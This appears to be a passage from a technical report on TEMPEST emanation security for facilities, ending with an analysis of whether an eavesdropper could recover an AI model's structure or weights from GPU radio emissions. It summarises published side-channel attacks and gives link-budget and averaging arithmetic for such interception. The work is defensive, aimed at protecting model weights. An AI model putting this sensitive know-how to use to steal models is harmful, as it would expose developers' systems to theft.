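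| Perishability | Useful for about ten years | A reason for caution |
| Physical control | A fence, guards day and night, escorts for cleaners, and authority to search vehicles and remove people | Inspectable space extends to the fence, 120 meters away |
| Equipment | Commercial computers with no rating | The reviewer assumes they need up to 100 meters |

The machines need at most 100 meters between them and uncontrolled ground and have 120, so their radio signals should be too weak to use by the time they reach it. The data line is optical fiber and the water pipe is plastic, so the power cable is the only metal path out. Suppose the manual's list calls for a power-line filter. The reviewer drops it, explaining that an outsider could reach the cable only beyond the fence and on the far side of a transformer, and that nobody nearby seems likely to try. The CTTA agrees, and the review ends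 with a finding that the office needs no countermeasures and an estimated cost of zero.

The next case differs only in physical control. The firm sells the eastern part of its site, and the new fence runs 12 meters from the office. The buyer is an American furniture distributor that rents out spare units to anyone. Neither the firm nor the government has any right to search the units.

The inspectable space has shrunk to 12 meters on that side, so the security office has to repeat the review. Equipment that may need 100 meters now has less than 20, and the CTTA asks for tests. They show that someone could recover data from the computers at up to 80 meters. The office needs protection, and the CTTA considers three options:

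- Moving the office to the middle of the remaining land would cost $20,000. The site is now 132 meters wide from east to west, so the office would be at most 66 meters from both fences. This does not contain the signals.
- Replacing the twelve computers with certified low-emission models would add $5,000 to the price of each, or $60,000 in total. These need about a meter of space, so they would contain the signals.
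- Building a shielded room would cost $350,000 and would also contain them.

The CTTA recommends the certified computers. The move is cheaper but inadequate, and the shielded room costs almost six times as much as the computers for the same result. The 1993 instruction also directs buyers to make every effort to choose certified machines from government or NATO product lists, so the firm cannot rely on a manufacturer's assurance alone.

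The result changed because a stranger could now rent a room within range and stay there undisturbed, even though the furniture distributor has done nothing suspicious and the data are no more valuable than before. The original finding might have stood if the terms of the sale had let government inspectors enter the units and remove an interceptor, since such legal authority can also make a space inspectable.

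### Where judgment enters and who can check it

Two competent reviewers could disagree about the first version of this office. One might keep the power-line filter because the data will stay useful for ten years and filters are fairly cheap, while the other might omit it because the office is rural and guarded. Both could cite the manual in support, and it doesn't specify which reasons should prevail.

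Other judgments come earlier and can matter more. The reviewer has to decide how much risk a foreign intelligence service would take to place a receiver nearby, which affects where the inspectable space ends. The reviewer may also have to choose a rating for untested equipment. In the example, assuming a rating of 100 meters made no difference because the fence was 120 meters away. If the fence had been 90 meters away, the same assumption would have sent the case to the CTTA as a possible hazard, even though the machines turned out to need only 80 meters.

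The distance bands and fixed lists of countermeasures limit how far reviewers can diverge. This partly addresses the Joint Security Commission's 1994 complaint that the national instruction contained no standard for judging a facility. But these are the Air Force's rules, and another agency's CTTA may use different ones.

The public cannot tell whether reviewers generally get these decisions right. The six factors and the SCIF checklist are public, so an outsider can see what a reviewer asks. But the conditions for reviewing domestic Secret facilities and the Air Force's criteria for requiring a review are not public, and the standard for testing equipment in the laboratory is classified Confidential. In 2012 the SCIF specifications also added a warning that linking a facility's location to information about threats may produce classified information.

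Some of this secrecy is justified. An adversary could use a published review that found no need for shielding to identify an unshielded building, and a published test result to work out how close they must get to intercept its emanations. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether similar sites received similar treatment, or learning how often a CTTA's assumptions later proved wrong.

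An auditor with a security clearance could do much better, because Air Force headquarters keeps the forms on which reviewers record the countermeasures they dropped or added, their reasons and the expected cost. The auditor could compare the files for twenty similar offices and look for differences that the written reasons fail to explain. This would show whether reviewers were consistent, but they might all have relied on the same mistaken estimate of the threat.

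## Controlled distance: inspectable space and facility zones

The land sale in the invented example was a problem because it shrank the office's inspectable space. The NSTISSC's 1993 instruction makes the CTTA responsible for determining how far that space extends. NATO and EU rules sort locations into facility zones according to how much the distance and structure weaken emanations before they reach uncontrolled ground.

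### The two tests for inspectable space

Under the US definition, a space is inspectable if interception there is impractical or if someone has the legal authority to find and remove an interceptor.

Suppose an office stands beside a flooded quarry that belongs to someone else. The occupants have no right to search anybody there, so the quarry fails the legal test. It still passes the technical test, because an eavesdropper could hardly keep an antenna and receiver running on open water in full view of the guards.

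Interception is practical from the parking lot outside a headquarters on an army base, since a driver could leave a receiver running in a van all day. The lot still counts as inspectable space because the military police have the authority to search the van and tow it away. A hotel across the street from a rented office does not count, because a guest can run a receiver behind a locked door and the office's occupants have no authority to search the room.

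The legal test requires someone to have the authority to remove a receiver, but it doesn't require anyone to look for one. Guards who never search vehicles will not find a receiver in a closed van. France has a stricter definition. ANSSI's *La protection contre les signaux compromettants* (2014), an instruction from the national cybersecurity agency, defines a TEMPEST security zone as an area with permanent arrangements to detect and prevent electronic eavesdropping and the planting of listening equipment. An unpatrolled parking lot would not qualify, however broad the guards' legal powers. A US reviewer can reach the same result by judgment, because the physical-control factor in a review covers patrols and warning signs as well as legal powers.

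The US definition also does not specify who must hold the authority. A company that owns its site can order a trespasser off it, but normally has no power to search a car parked lawfully on the street outside, and the police need legal grounds to do so. In a foreign country, the local police may have ample powers, but these help little if their own government is doing the listening. The sensible reading is that the authority must belong to the occupants or to a government they trust.

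The technical test depends on an estimate of what an eavesdropper can do, and that estimate can be wrong or go out of date. Gabrielson warns that it is risky to assume a site is safe because nobody could bring a receiver close enough unobserved. He adds that site surveys seldom include a comprehensive analysis of how emanations weaken on their way out. A better receiver can make eavesdropping practical from ground where it was previously impractical, even if nothing at the site changes, but a right to search that ground remains just as useful.

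### Floors above and below

The definition covers three dimensions because radio signals pass through floors and ceilings as well as walls. Suppose an agency rents the third floor of a building in the middle of a guarded estate, 150 meters from the fence, and a private company rents the fourth. The agency has 150 meters of inspectable space in every horizontal direction but only about three meters above its computers, so an eavesdropper would choose to listen from the fourth floor.

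NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) uses the term "common wall facility" for one that shares a building, wall, floor or ceiling with areas that are not inspectable. Such a facility may need extra precautions regardless of its distance from the street. Any facility with less than 8 meters of inspectable space may also need them. In an ordinary office building, an 8-meter space would include the floors directly above and below.

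Ordinary building materials do little to weaken signals. According to Gabrielson, brick, block and unreinforced concrete have no effect below 300 megahertz (MHz) and weaken signals by only about 5 decibels (dB) above that. A signal that loses 5 dB keeps more than half its original field strength. The steel in a reinforced floor should block more, but a reviewer would need to measure how much.

Occupants may therefore get more for their money by renting the floor above than by shielding their own. They also need to know what is below them, since a stranger in a public garage or utility tunnel can be as close as one in an upstairs office.

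### How officials assign a zone

A wall that blocks radio signals can substitute for extra distance, and zoning accounts for both. *TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024) explains that the French, NATO and European standards each cover equipment testing, facility zoning and installation rules. The French procedure starts with the room, then moves to the choice of equipment and its installation. Under the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019), an organization can either zone its facility and use equipment tested to match, or run its systems inside a shielded enclosure.

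To zone a building, a team measures its attenuation, or how much a signal weakens on the way out. The team transmits a known signal from where the equipment will stand and measures what arrives at the edge of controlled ground. NSTISSC describes measurements in four frequency bands between 10 and 1,000 MHz. The team compares these with a reference reading from two antennas 20 meters apart in an open field, and any loss beyond the reference is credited to the building.

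For example, a steel-framed building might stand 25 meters from its fence. Gabrielson gives 20 dB as the average attenuation for buildings with grounded steel beams, though it varies with the spacing of the beams. A loss of 20 dB cuts the field to a tenth, as would moving ten times as far away on open ground, so the building performs roughly as if its fence were 250 meters away. In his slides, he places a site in the zone that starts at 100 meters if it has the equivalent of 20 meters of open space plus at least 16 dB of attenuation. This building qualifies, though it would not if it had brick walls and a wooden frame.

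If nobody has measured the building, the US guidance uses distance alone, with the same three bands as the Air Force manual. Zone A is under 20 meters, Zone B is 20 to 100 meters, and Zone C is anything beyond that. Gabrielson's slides add a Zone D, which begins at 1,300 meters or the equivalent.

A measured zone is better evidence than an assumed one, but it applies only to a particular place inside the building, and in France officials assign it to a single room or office. New windows or a new cable duct could make the zoning wrong. The bands in the 1995 guidance also stop at 1,000 MHz, while modern processors run at clock rates well above that, so a building zoned by this method could leak at frequencies that nobody measured.

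### Matching equipment to a zone

ANSSI classifies equipment separately from facility zones, using the three levels of the NATO standard SDIP-27. Level A has the strictest limits on emissions and Level C the loosest. France also recognizes cheaper "zone 1" and "zone 2" equipment, which meets the Level B or Level C limits for radiated electric fields, but laboratories do not test the emissions it puts onto its cables. The 2012 edition of the EU Council's guidelines uses the same set of classes.

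A good building can then make up for noisy equipment, and quiet equipment for a poor building. The exact thresholds are harder to find. France keeps its zoning criteria in a restricted directive, and the EU guidelines refer to a separate zoning document without giving its distances. Germany publishes its own bands in BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*, a web page from the federal cybersecurity agency:

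| Distance band | German zone | Minimum equipment, up to Geheim (secret) | Minimum equipment, up to VS-Vertraulich (confidential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 8 to 20 meters | 0 | Level A | Zone 1 |
| Over 20 to 100 meters | 1 | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Over 100 to 1,000 meters | 2 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| Over 1,000 meters | 3 | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

These figures are probably a fair guide to NATO and EU practice, because the Council drafts its TEMPEST documents to be compatible with NATO's and member states' own. They still vary between countries; Germany, for instance, has four zones and France has three.

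A German ministry that wants to process secret information in a building 60 meters from uncontrolled ground needs Zone 1 devices, because the building is in zone 1. If it handles nothing above confidential there, it can buy Zone 2 devices. At a site with 150 meters of controlled ground, Zone 2 devices are enough for secret information too. At a site with more than a kilometer, the ministry needs only Zone 3 devices, and BSI reports that many unmodified commercial machines already meet that standard.

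A ministry with only 15 meters of controlled distance would have to buy Level A equipment, which is noticeably more expensive because it must keep emissions very low both through the air and along cables. Whatever its class, each device must pass an emission test before it handles classified information, so even a ministry with a kilometer of empty land cannot use an untested computer from a shop.

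### A table or a judgment

The US guidance also has a table, in which NSTISSC pairs facility zones with equipment ratings much as the Air Force manual does. The letters are confusing because Zone A means the least radiation for equipment but the least protection for a facility. At 60 meters, equipment with the middle rating gets recommendations without a warning, while equipment with the lowest rating, or none, gets a warning and a referral to the authorities.

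The engineering is therefore similar in both countries, where a building with 20 to 100 meters of controlled distance goes with equipment of roughly the second-strictest class, at least for secret information in Germany. The main difference is that the German table sets a binding minimum, while in the United States only the measures that a CTTA specifies for the site apply. A U.S. organization should not commit money without the CTTA's agreement. If the CTTA finds that a rural office needs no countermeasures, the U.S. table has no effect there.

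The German approach makes the outcome predictable. A buyer can look up the minimum requirement before signing a lease, and an auditor can later check compliance by measuring the distance and reviewing a list of devices. Two ministries with the same distance and classification must meet the same minimum. The earlier comparison of US reviewers suggests that a CTTA system may not achieve this consistency.

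But the table has only two inputs, the zone and the classification. For the same zone and classification, a building surrounded by farms has the same requirements as one beside a hostile embassy. Moving a fence from 99 to 101 meters changes the required equipment even though the physical risk is almost the same. The US method can account for neighbors, the volume of information and how long it stays valuable, but it can require too much or too little protection if the CTTA misjudges these factors.

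European practice also leaves some room for judgment. ANSSI expects organizations to establish the threat level and conditions of use before choosing protection, and France allows an on-site evaluation of a whole system instead of the usual procedure. The German table is the easier model for a company with no CTTA to copy. The company could use the table for a first estimate, then consider whether an unusual neighbor or unusually valuable data justifies something stricter.

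The 2012 removal of "inspectable space" from the TEMPEST checklist in the SCIF specifications is weak evidence that the US was moving away from the concept. The TEMPEST Advisory Group requested the removal, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center recorded no reason for the request. The same revision removed references to "Red-SCI" information and a mention of cell phones and Bluetooth.

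This shows only that the group did not want the term in that form. The checklist covers only SCIFs and does not set the national definition, and the 2020 edition still uses the term once. One possible explanation, which is only a guess, is that the CTTA determines the inspectable space, so applicants could not be expected to know where it ended. Plain questions about fences and neighbors would give the CTTA the facts needed to decide.

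### Pipes, cables and transmitters

Distance and zones mainly protect against signals that travel through the air. According to ANSSI, those signals can travel up to a few dozen meters, but signals conducted along metal can travel several hundred. Conducted signals go farther because a pipe or cable guides the energy along one path instead of letting it spread in all directions. A site with 100 meters of guarded ground may therefore contain its radio emissions but still leak signals along a metal water main.

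Some fortuitous conductors are less obvious than the pipes, ducts and wires that applicants trace for the SCIF checklist. NSTISSC notes that an optical fiber cable may contain a steel strengthening wire, which conducts electricity even though the fiber does not. The metal conduit around a cable can also carry a signal out, even if the cable itself is filtered.

The usual remedy is to replace a short section of the pipe or duct with a nonconductive material where it leaves the inspectable space. Building codes can prevent this because they may prohibit some materials in sprinklers or pressurized pipes, and they require grounding of certain metal parts for safety. The alternatives are to move the equipment away from the conductor or to ground the conductor in a particular way. All of these measures are much easier to take during the building's design.

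The US table's recommendations on fortuitous conductors become less strict as distance increases. In Zone A, it recommends keeping even the best-rated equipment 50 centimeters from any such conductor that leaves the inspectable space, and other equipment one meter away. In Zone B, this applies only to equipment with the lowest rating or none, and in Zone C it applies to no equipment. The guidance doesn't explain why. Perhaps its drafters expected a signal to fade over 100 meters of pipe, but ANSSI's estimate of several hundred meters leaves little margin, so a reviewer dealing with a capable adversary would do well to trace the pipes anyway.

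Power cables need no filters if the facility's transformer is within the inspectable space and supplies an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A data center's load is many times larger, so one with its own substation inside that space would appear to need no power filters. But the rule dates from 1995 and was probably based on the assumption that different machines would mask one another's signals. Processors working in step may not provide that masking.

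Radio transmitters can extend the range much further. If an emanation leaks into a transmitter's circuits, the transmitter may broadcast it along with its own signal, and ANSSI warns of interception over very long distances. NSTISSC recommends banning transmitters from rooms used for classified processing, and a CTTA must review any exception. By the same reasoning, a site owner should be wary of renting roof space to a mobile phone company.

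### Roads, visitors and aircraft

A site's inspectable space can end well inside its outer boundary. Suppose a company's fence is 300 meters from its building, but a public road crosses the land 40 meters from the building. The company cannot stop or search the traffic, so the road fails the legal test. A CTTA might still accept the road on technical grounds if passing cars are within range for only a few seconds and cannot stop there. A bus stop or a row of parking spaces would change that assessment.

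An easement, a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose, causes a similar problem. A utility crew with the right to maintain a buried cable can park near the building all day without attracting attention, and the landowner may have no right to search its van. The cable may also be a fortuitous conductor. A buyer should check the title documents as well as the map, and try to negotiate escorts or inspection rights before the purchase, while the seller and the utility still have a reason to agree.

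Controlled ground also protects only against people it keeps out. For SCIFs on US-controlled premises, NSTISSC considered an attack from the surrounding rooms unlikely because only Americans with security clearances could enter them. This reasoning does not apply to a building where uncleared cleaners, repair crews and equipment suppliers come and go. Any of them could leave a small receiver a few meters from the machines. Escorting them and searching bags and rooms protects against that threat better than adding another 50 meters of land.

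The space above a site is the hardest part to control. Inspectable space is three-dimensional by definition, but the 1995 guidance discusses aircraft only as places to install classified equipment. In the United States, the federal government regulates airspace, and a private landowner generally may not jam or shoot down a drone. A drone hovering 60 meters above a roof would be much closer to the computers than a van at a fence 300 meters away.

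Small drones are somewhat less worrying under the technical test, because they are noisy, can carry only a light receiver and usually have to land within about half an hour. Bell's engineers, by contrast, recorded for an hour from a fixed position on Varick Street. A drone that landed on the roof could listen for much longer from only a few meters above the machines. The owner would have the right to remove it from the roof, but guards would have to check there often enough to find it.

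## Estimating how far signals from a GPU hall can be received

Whether a fence 300 meters from a building is far enough depends on how strong the building's signals are when they reach it. An AI data hall consists mainly of servers full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models. A reviewer has to estimate whether someone at the edge of the inspectable space could receive a useful signal from those chips. The calculation is short, but two of its inputs are poorly known: how strongly a production server radiates, and how much of that radiation depends on the model it is running.

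### The terms of the estimate

The formal vulnerability analysis Gabrielson describes covers the strength of the source, the loss through the structure, the effect of windows and doors, and the loss over open space to a possible hidden receiver. It also covers fortuitous conductors, which need a separate estimate. To predict reception, the reviewer also needs to know the background radio noise and the gain of the eavesdropper's antenna, which is how much more power it collects from the direction it points in than an antenna that receives equally from every direction.

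Engineers state all of these in decibels, so that they can add and subtract instead of multiplying. A change of 20 dB is a factor of ten in field strength, or a hundred in power, and 6 dB is a factor of about two in field strength. For radio signals, the estimate is:

margin = E − 20 log₁₀(d ÷ 10) − W + G − N

Here E is the field strength 10 meters from the equipment, d is the distance to the receiver in meters, W is the loss through the walls, G is the antenna gain, and N is the field strength that would give the same reading as the background noise. If the margin is positive, the signal is stronger than the noise and a receiver could detect the equipment, although extracting information from the signal is much harder.

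### Near and far fields

The distance term in the formula assumes that the signal has become a radio wave. Very close to a wire, in the region called the near field, most of the energy in the fields flows out and back in each cycle. The fields of a small source have parts that weaken with the cube and the square of the distance, which dominate near the source, and a part that weakens only in proportion to the distance. This last part carries energy away and is the only one that matters far from the source.

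The near field gives way to the far field at a distance equal to the wavelength divided by 2π. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), where the wavelength is 30 centimeters, that is about 5 centimeters. At 1 MHz it is about 48 meters. Doubling the distance can cut the field strength to an eighth (a loss of 18 dB) well inside this boundary, but only to half (6 dB) in the far field.

A GPU's memory runs at gigahertz frequencies, so almost everywhere outside the server's case is in the far field. A 1 MHz disturbance from a power supply stays in the near field across much of the site and fades quickly in the air, but it can travel out along a power cable. A weak reading from an antenna at the fence therefore does not rule out a leak at low frequencies.

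For sources that are large compared with the wavelength, engineers use another boundary, which is twice the square of the source's width divided by the wavelength. In *Kraken*, a study of GPU emanations, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to a chip 2.5 centimeters across at 2.565 GHz and got about 1 centimeter, though they cautioned that the chip itself might not be the part that radiates. For a server 80 centimeters long at 500 MHz, it gives about 2 meters. A measurement made 10 meters from the server is well beyond that boundary, so it is a reasonable starting point for estimating the field at 200 meters.

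### An illustrative hall

The legal limit on emissions can stand in for the missing figure on production servers. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits emissions from digital equipment to prevent interference with radio services. eCFR's *§ 15.109 Radiated emission limits* gives the current figures. Class A equipment, the category for commercial and industrial sites, may produce no more than 210 microvolts per meter (46.4 dB above 1 microvolt per meter) at a distance of 10 meters between 216 and 960 MHz.

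Suppose one server just meets this limit and stands in a steel-framed building that weakens signals by 20 dB, the average Gabrielson gives for grounded beams. The eavesdropper has a directional antenna with a gain of 10 dB and a receiver tuned to 500 MHz with a bandwidth of 120 kHz, the usual bandwidth for testing equipment at these frequencies.

Heat produces some radio noise even where there are no other sources. In this band, that thermal noise is equivalent to a field about 8 dB above 1 microvolt per meter. Cars, power lines and other electronics add to it, especially in towns, so an estimate based on thermal noise alone overstates how far away an eavesdropper could receive the signals. A reviewer should therefore measure the noise at the actual site.

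| Step | At 200 meters | At 1 kilometer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 10 meters (dB above 1 microvolt per meter) | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Loss over distance | −26 | −40 |
| Assumed loss through walls | −20 | −20 |
| Field at the receiver | 0.4 | −13.6 |
| Assumed antenna gain | +10 | +10 |
| Thermal noise | −8 | −8 |
| Margin over noise | 2.4 | −11.6 |

The eavesdropper could barely detect this server from 200 meters and would need a better antenna or more processing at 1 kilometer. The result depends heavily on the walls. Gabrielson gives an attenuation of about 5 dB for plain brick at this frequency, which would raise both margins by 15 dB. He gives about 90 dB for a single-walled shielded room at 1 GHz, which would lower them by roughly 70 dB.

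The FCC limit is a rough guide to the risk because it covers everything the server emits, from fan controllers as well as processors, whether or not the emission changes with the data. If the part that reveals something about the model were a hundredth of the total field strength, the margin at 200 meters would fall by 40 dB, to about −38 dB.

An eavesdropper can also have more signal to work with than the limit implies. Manufacturers meet limits like this partly by varying clock frequencies slightly, which spreads the energy over more of the spectrum. The test reading drops because less energy falls in any one band, but the energy is still emitted. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, recorded a GPU from 2 meters away and largely reversed the spreading, which revealed signal features that ordinary filtering had lost.

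Another difficulty is that the distant GPU experiments used signals at 1.7, 2.565 and about 5 GHz, all above both the 216 to 960 MHz band and the range of the 1995 zoning measurements. Above 960 MHz, the Class A limit rises to 300 microvolts per meter, about 3 dB higher than in the 216 to 960 MHz band.

### Masking by other machines

A hall of 10,000 such servers, each at the limit, emits 10,000 times the power of one server, or 40 dB more, because their radio waves are not in step and so their powers add. The margin for the whole hall is about 42 dB at 200 meters and 28 dB at 1 kilometer. Someone a kilometer away could easily tell whether the hall was running.

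Picking out one server's signal is harder because the other 9,999 servers act as noise. Each server's signal is 40 dB weaker than the rest combined. The old rule about running ten teletypewriters at once provided only about 10 dB of masking.

In this example, moving the fence from 200 meters to 1 kilometer barely helps against someone trying to isolate one server's signal, because the masking noise from neighboring servers fades at the same rate as the signal. Extra distance helps again once the hall's combined emissions fall to the level of the background noise, which would happen at about 1 kilometer if every server emitted 30 dB less than the limit allows.

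The 40 dB figure also depends on the eavesdropper being about equally far from every server. If a receiver is 2 meters from the target server and typically 50 meters from the others, the signal from each of the others is about 28 dB weaker than the target's. Together they provide only about 12 dB of masking. The hall therefore masks the target much less reliably from a receiver in the next room than from one beyond the fence.

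### What averaging can recover

If a target emits the same signal repeatedly, an eavesdropper can overcome noise by recording many repetitions, lining them up and adding them together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of recordings, while random noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number.

Adding 10,000 recordings together makes the signal 10,000 times as large and the noise 100 times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio in field strength improves by a factor of 100, or 40 dB. This offsets the masking from 10,000 similar servers, but leaves the signal only as strong as the noise. Gaining another 10 dB would take 100,000 recordings in total.

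Averaging works only on the part of a signal that stays the same, and that part differs between training a model and using it. During training, the servers repeat the same sequence of operations but adjust the weights after each step, so averaging over thousands of steps would sharpen the pattern that reveals the model's structure while blurring the values of its weights. Once a finished model is answering users' requests, its weights stay fixed, but the inputs keep changing. An eavesdropper could send their own requests, but they might not know which server would handle them or what other requests it would process at the same time.

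The recordings must also line up to within the duration of the detail the eavesdropper wants. An error of 10 microseconds hardly matters for a layer that runs several milliseconds, but it would completely blur a difference that lasts one processor clock cycle, which is less than a billionth of a second.

### Does training in step add signals or blur them?

In the basic form of large-scale training, thousands of GPUs hold copies of the same model, process different examples at about the same time, then wait while they combine their results. For larger models, engineers also divide the layers or calculations among GPUs, which complicates this pattern of computing and waiting.

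The GPUs' radio waves would still not add crest to crest. That would require their clocks to agree to within a small fraction of a billionth of a second and the receiver to be in the right place. But the strength of those waves rises and falls as the GPUs move from one operation to the next. If thousands of GPUs change operations at nearly the same time, the strength of the hall's combined signal rises and falls in the same rhythm.

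Synchronized training probably makes the slow pattern in the machines' signals add up while the fine detail blurs. The slow pattern could reveal when each step begins, how long it takes, and perhaps something about the sequence of layers. The detail that depends on individual weights would blur because the machines differ slightly in timing and work on different examples and parts of the model. This follows from how signals add, but it needs testing in a real hall.

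Jaikaran and Benson suggest in the CRS memorandum that cloud computing brings masking as a side benefit. They are probably right about a hall where thousands of customers run unrelated work and an eavesdropper outside the fence is looking for one machine. In a hall devoted to a single training run, the other machines may reinforce each machine's emission pattern instead of hiding it.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), tested a different source of interference by placing a busy Wi-Fi router near a GPU while recording it. The router used a frequency close to the one they were monitoring. With the router 1 meter from the computer, their software correctly labeled 88.4 percent of the recording, down from 97.1 percent. At 2 meters, it correctly labeled 96.6 percent. This shows that ordinary radio interference gives little protection, but the test did not cover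 interference from thousands of similar GPUs on the same frequency.

The paper also mentions running dummy models on the same GPU as a countermeasure, but notes that this can greatly slow the real work. Other customers' work can mask the signals without dummy models, but the operator cannot count on it because those customers may be idle when the valuable model is running.

### Learning a model's structure

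Published GPU experiments have been most successful at recovering a model's structure, meaning the number, types, order and settings of its layers. Someone who has the structure but not the weights must still train the model.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable. Different operations draw different amounts of current, and the current drops sharply between operations. On an Nvidia Titan V, a high-end desktop card, they correctly identified the operation for 96.8 percent of the signal samples. They recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks.

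Their sensor had to be that close because it picked up only signals below about 24 kilohertz. At those frequencies the near field extends about 2 kilometers, so the magnetic signal fades steeply with distance across the whole site, and little of it radiates as radio waves.

The slow pattern can travel much farther if a faster signal carries it. The clock that drives a GPU's memory radiates at gigahertz frequencies, and this radiation varies in strength as the chip reads and writes data, much as an AM radio wave does to carry speech. Liang and colleagues used this signal to study an Nvidia RTX 2080, a desktop gaming card, from 2 meters away. By inspecting the signal by eye, they could recognize the main layers of two well-known image networks, including through a 16-centimeter drywall partition. They also estimated some of the layers' settings from how long the layers ran. They described the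 results as preliminary and gave no overall success rate. Short layers were hard to tell apart, and small inputs produced too little signal.

Xiao and colleagues automated the process and extended its range. They tested their software on five RTX cards from Nvidia's 30 and 40 series, normally from 1 meter away, using 260 networks that were new to the software. It correctly identified the layer type for 97.6 percent of the time steps in the recordings, and 94.0 percent of the layers' settings. The recordings averaged only 0.12 seconds.

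The percentage for time steps somewhat overstates the result, because long layers count for more than short ones. The recovered lists of layers needed about one correction for every seven entries to match the real ones. The software also recognizes only the kinds of layer it was trained on. Labeling accuracy fell to about 70 percent when it was trained on one generation of cards and tested on the other.

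The method worked at up to 6 meters. On one card, accuracy was 86.7 percent at 5 meters and 42.3 percent at 7, though the extra distance weakened the signal by only about 3 dB. Accuracy can evidently fall quickly once noise exceeds the signal. A concrete wall reduced the accuracy of the layer labels by only about a percentage point, which fits Gabrielson's low figures for ordinary building materials. In a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna, the method worked from more than 10 meters away.

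Increasing the distance from 6 meters to 200 would weaken the signal by another 30 dB, and a steel-framed building might weaken it by 20 dB more. In principle, averaging about 100,000 aligned repetitions would make up for this 50 dB loss, and a larger antenna would reduce the number needed. This is a crude extrapolation from single desktop cards. It suggests that 200 meters of controlled ground makes an attack on a model's structure difficult but not physically impossible.

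The value of a recovered network structure depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues retrained four of their recovered image networks on the victims' own training data, and the retrained networks came within 1 percentage point of the originals' accuracy. They also used recovered structures to make altered images that fooled the victim networks more often. Those networks were cheap to train, but a rival who learned the structure of a frontier language model would gain some design secrets and still have to gather the data and pay for the training run.

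### Copying the weights

To copy weights, an eavesdropper needs a signal that changes with individual values. Maia and colleagues found that the signal they measured changed with the kind of operation, not the values involved. Liang and colleagues state that their method cannot steal a model's parameters, which include its weights.

An attacker can recover some weights with a probe almost touching the chip. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used a probe over the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, to tell 15 known image networks apart, but not to recover their weights. *Kraken*, a later paper with the same lead author, describes an attack on a two-layer image network running on a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, that recovered all 288 weights in the first layer.

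This typically took at most a few hundred thousand recordings, while an earlier attack by some of the same researchers had needed millions. The researchers also chose the network's inputs so that each result depended on one unknown weight. They expected to need more recordings without that control.

*Kraken* then tested whether weights could be detected from farther away. The target was Llama 3.2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights, running on an RTX 4090 desktop card with the antenna 1 meter away behind glass. Averaging the 2 million recordings in groups of 500 gave a gain of about 27 dB.

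The researchers tested one weight in each of three large tables of weights in the model's first layer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth, and ranked those values by how well each matched the signal. The true value ranked first in one table, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is evidence that weights affect the signal at 1 meter, but only one of the three attempts identified the correct weight.

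The scenario also favored the attacker. It assumed that a developer had adapted a known open model with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of weights. An attacker could download the open model and would need to steal only that small set. However, the experiment tested weights from the open model itself, not weights trained with LoRA.

An attacker has no such shortcut with a frontier developer's own model and, as Horvath and colleagues point out, would have to recover every weight. They calculate that an attacker who doesn't know the neighboring weights might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. Their calculation also assumes the attacker can hold part of the input fixed, which is difficult with a language model and might require tampering with the chip. They conclude that exploiting the distant signal is "not yet practical".

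The gap between structure and weights may arise partly because they depend on different signals. Horvath and colleagues found that the memory clock radiated much more strongly than the processor's clock, but they measured the processor's signal because they expected it to carry more detail about the numbers. The memory clock's signal is easier to receive but mostly reveals structure.

The sheer size of the weights is a further obstacle. The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets a ceiling on how much information a noisy channel can carry:

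C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If a server's signal is 40 dB below the noise from neighboring servers, S/N is 1 to 10,000, and C is about 17 bits per second in a band 120 kilohertz wide.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, studies deliberate secret transmissions, which offer a comparison. It calculates that sending out a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each would take more than three years at 5,000 bits per second. At 17 bits per second, it would take about a thousand years. A model with a trillion such weights would take about 50 years even at the faster rate.

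These times alone do not rule out theft. If the server leaked equally across a band 1 GHz wide, at the same signal-to-noise ratio, the ceiling would rise to about 144,000 bits per second and the time for the smaller model would fall to about 45 days. But the theorem assumes a sender who encodes a message as efficiently as possible. A GPU that leaks by accident would deliver far less, mixed with inputs and intermediate results that the eavesdropper does not want.

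Copying a frontier model's full weights from outside a data center looks far beyond anything demonstrated publicly. Recovering parts of the model's structure is a more realistic concern. A reviewer should still leave some margin, because a building may stand for decades and the published range for recovering structure grew from millimeters to 6 meters in about five years. State agencies may also have better, unpublished methods.

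### The missing measurement

No public measurement of emanations from a production AI hall seems to exist. The experiments described here used single desktop cards or small developer boards. Xiao and colleagues leave systems with several GPUs to future work, though they suggest that an eavesdropper could use several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals.

A production server could be easier or harder to read than a desktop card. Above 960 MHz, the FCC allows Class A equipment to produce twice the field strength it allows for home equipment at the same distance. But data-center servers sit in metal cases inside metal racks. Their GPUs also generally have memory in the same package as the processor, with much shorter wires than on a gaming card, so the memory signal that worked best in the experiments may be weaker.

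A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty at its own site by recording signals at the fence and on the power cables and pipes that leave the building while a test model runs. The recordings should cover frequencies up to at least 6 GHz, well beyond the old zoning range. The developer could repeat them with the model stopped, and again with it running but the servers deliberately out of step. If a repeating pattern appeared only when the servers were in step, it would show that synchronized training had weakened the masking. A recording with no visible pattern would be less conclusive, because an eavesdropper who averaged several weeks of recordings might still find one.

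## How nearby adversaries and host countries are rated

A signal that reaches the fence does harm only if someone there is able and willing to record it. US officials rate the country where a facility stands, because the host government has the best opportunity to listen. They also check whether other countries that exploit emanations have premises nearby. Most of the ratings are secret, but the public rules show how officials use them.

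### The three threat environments

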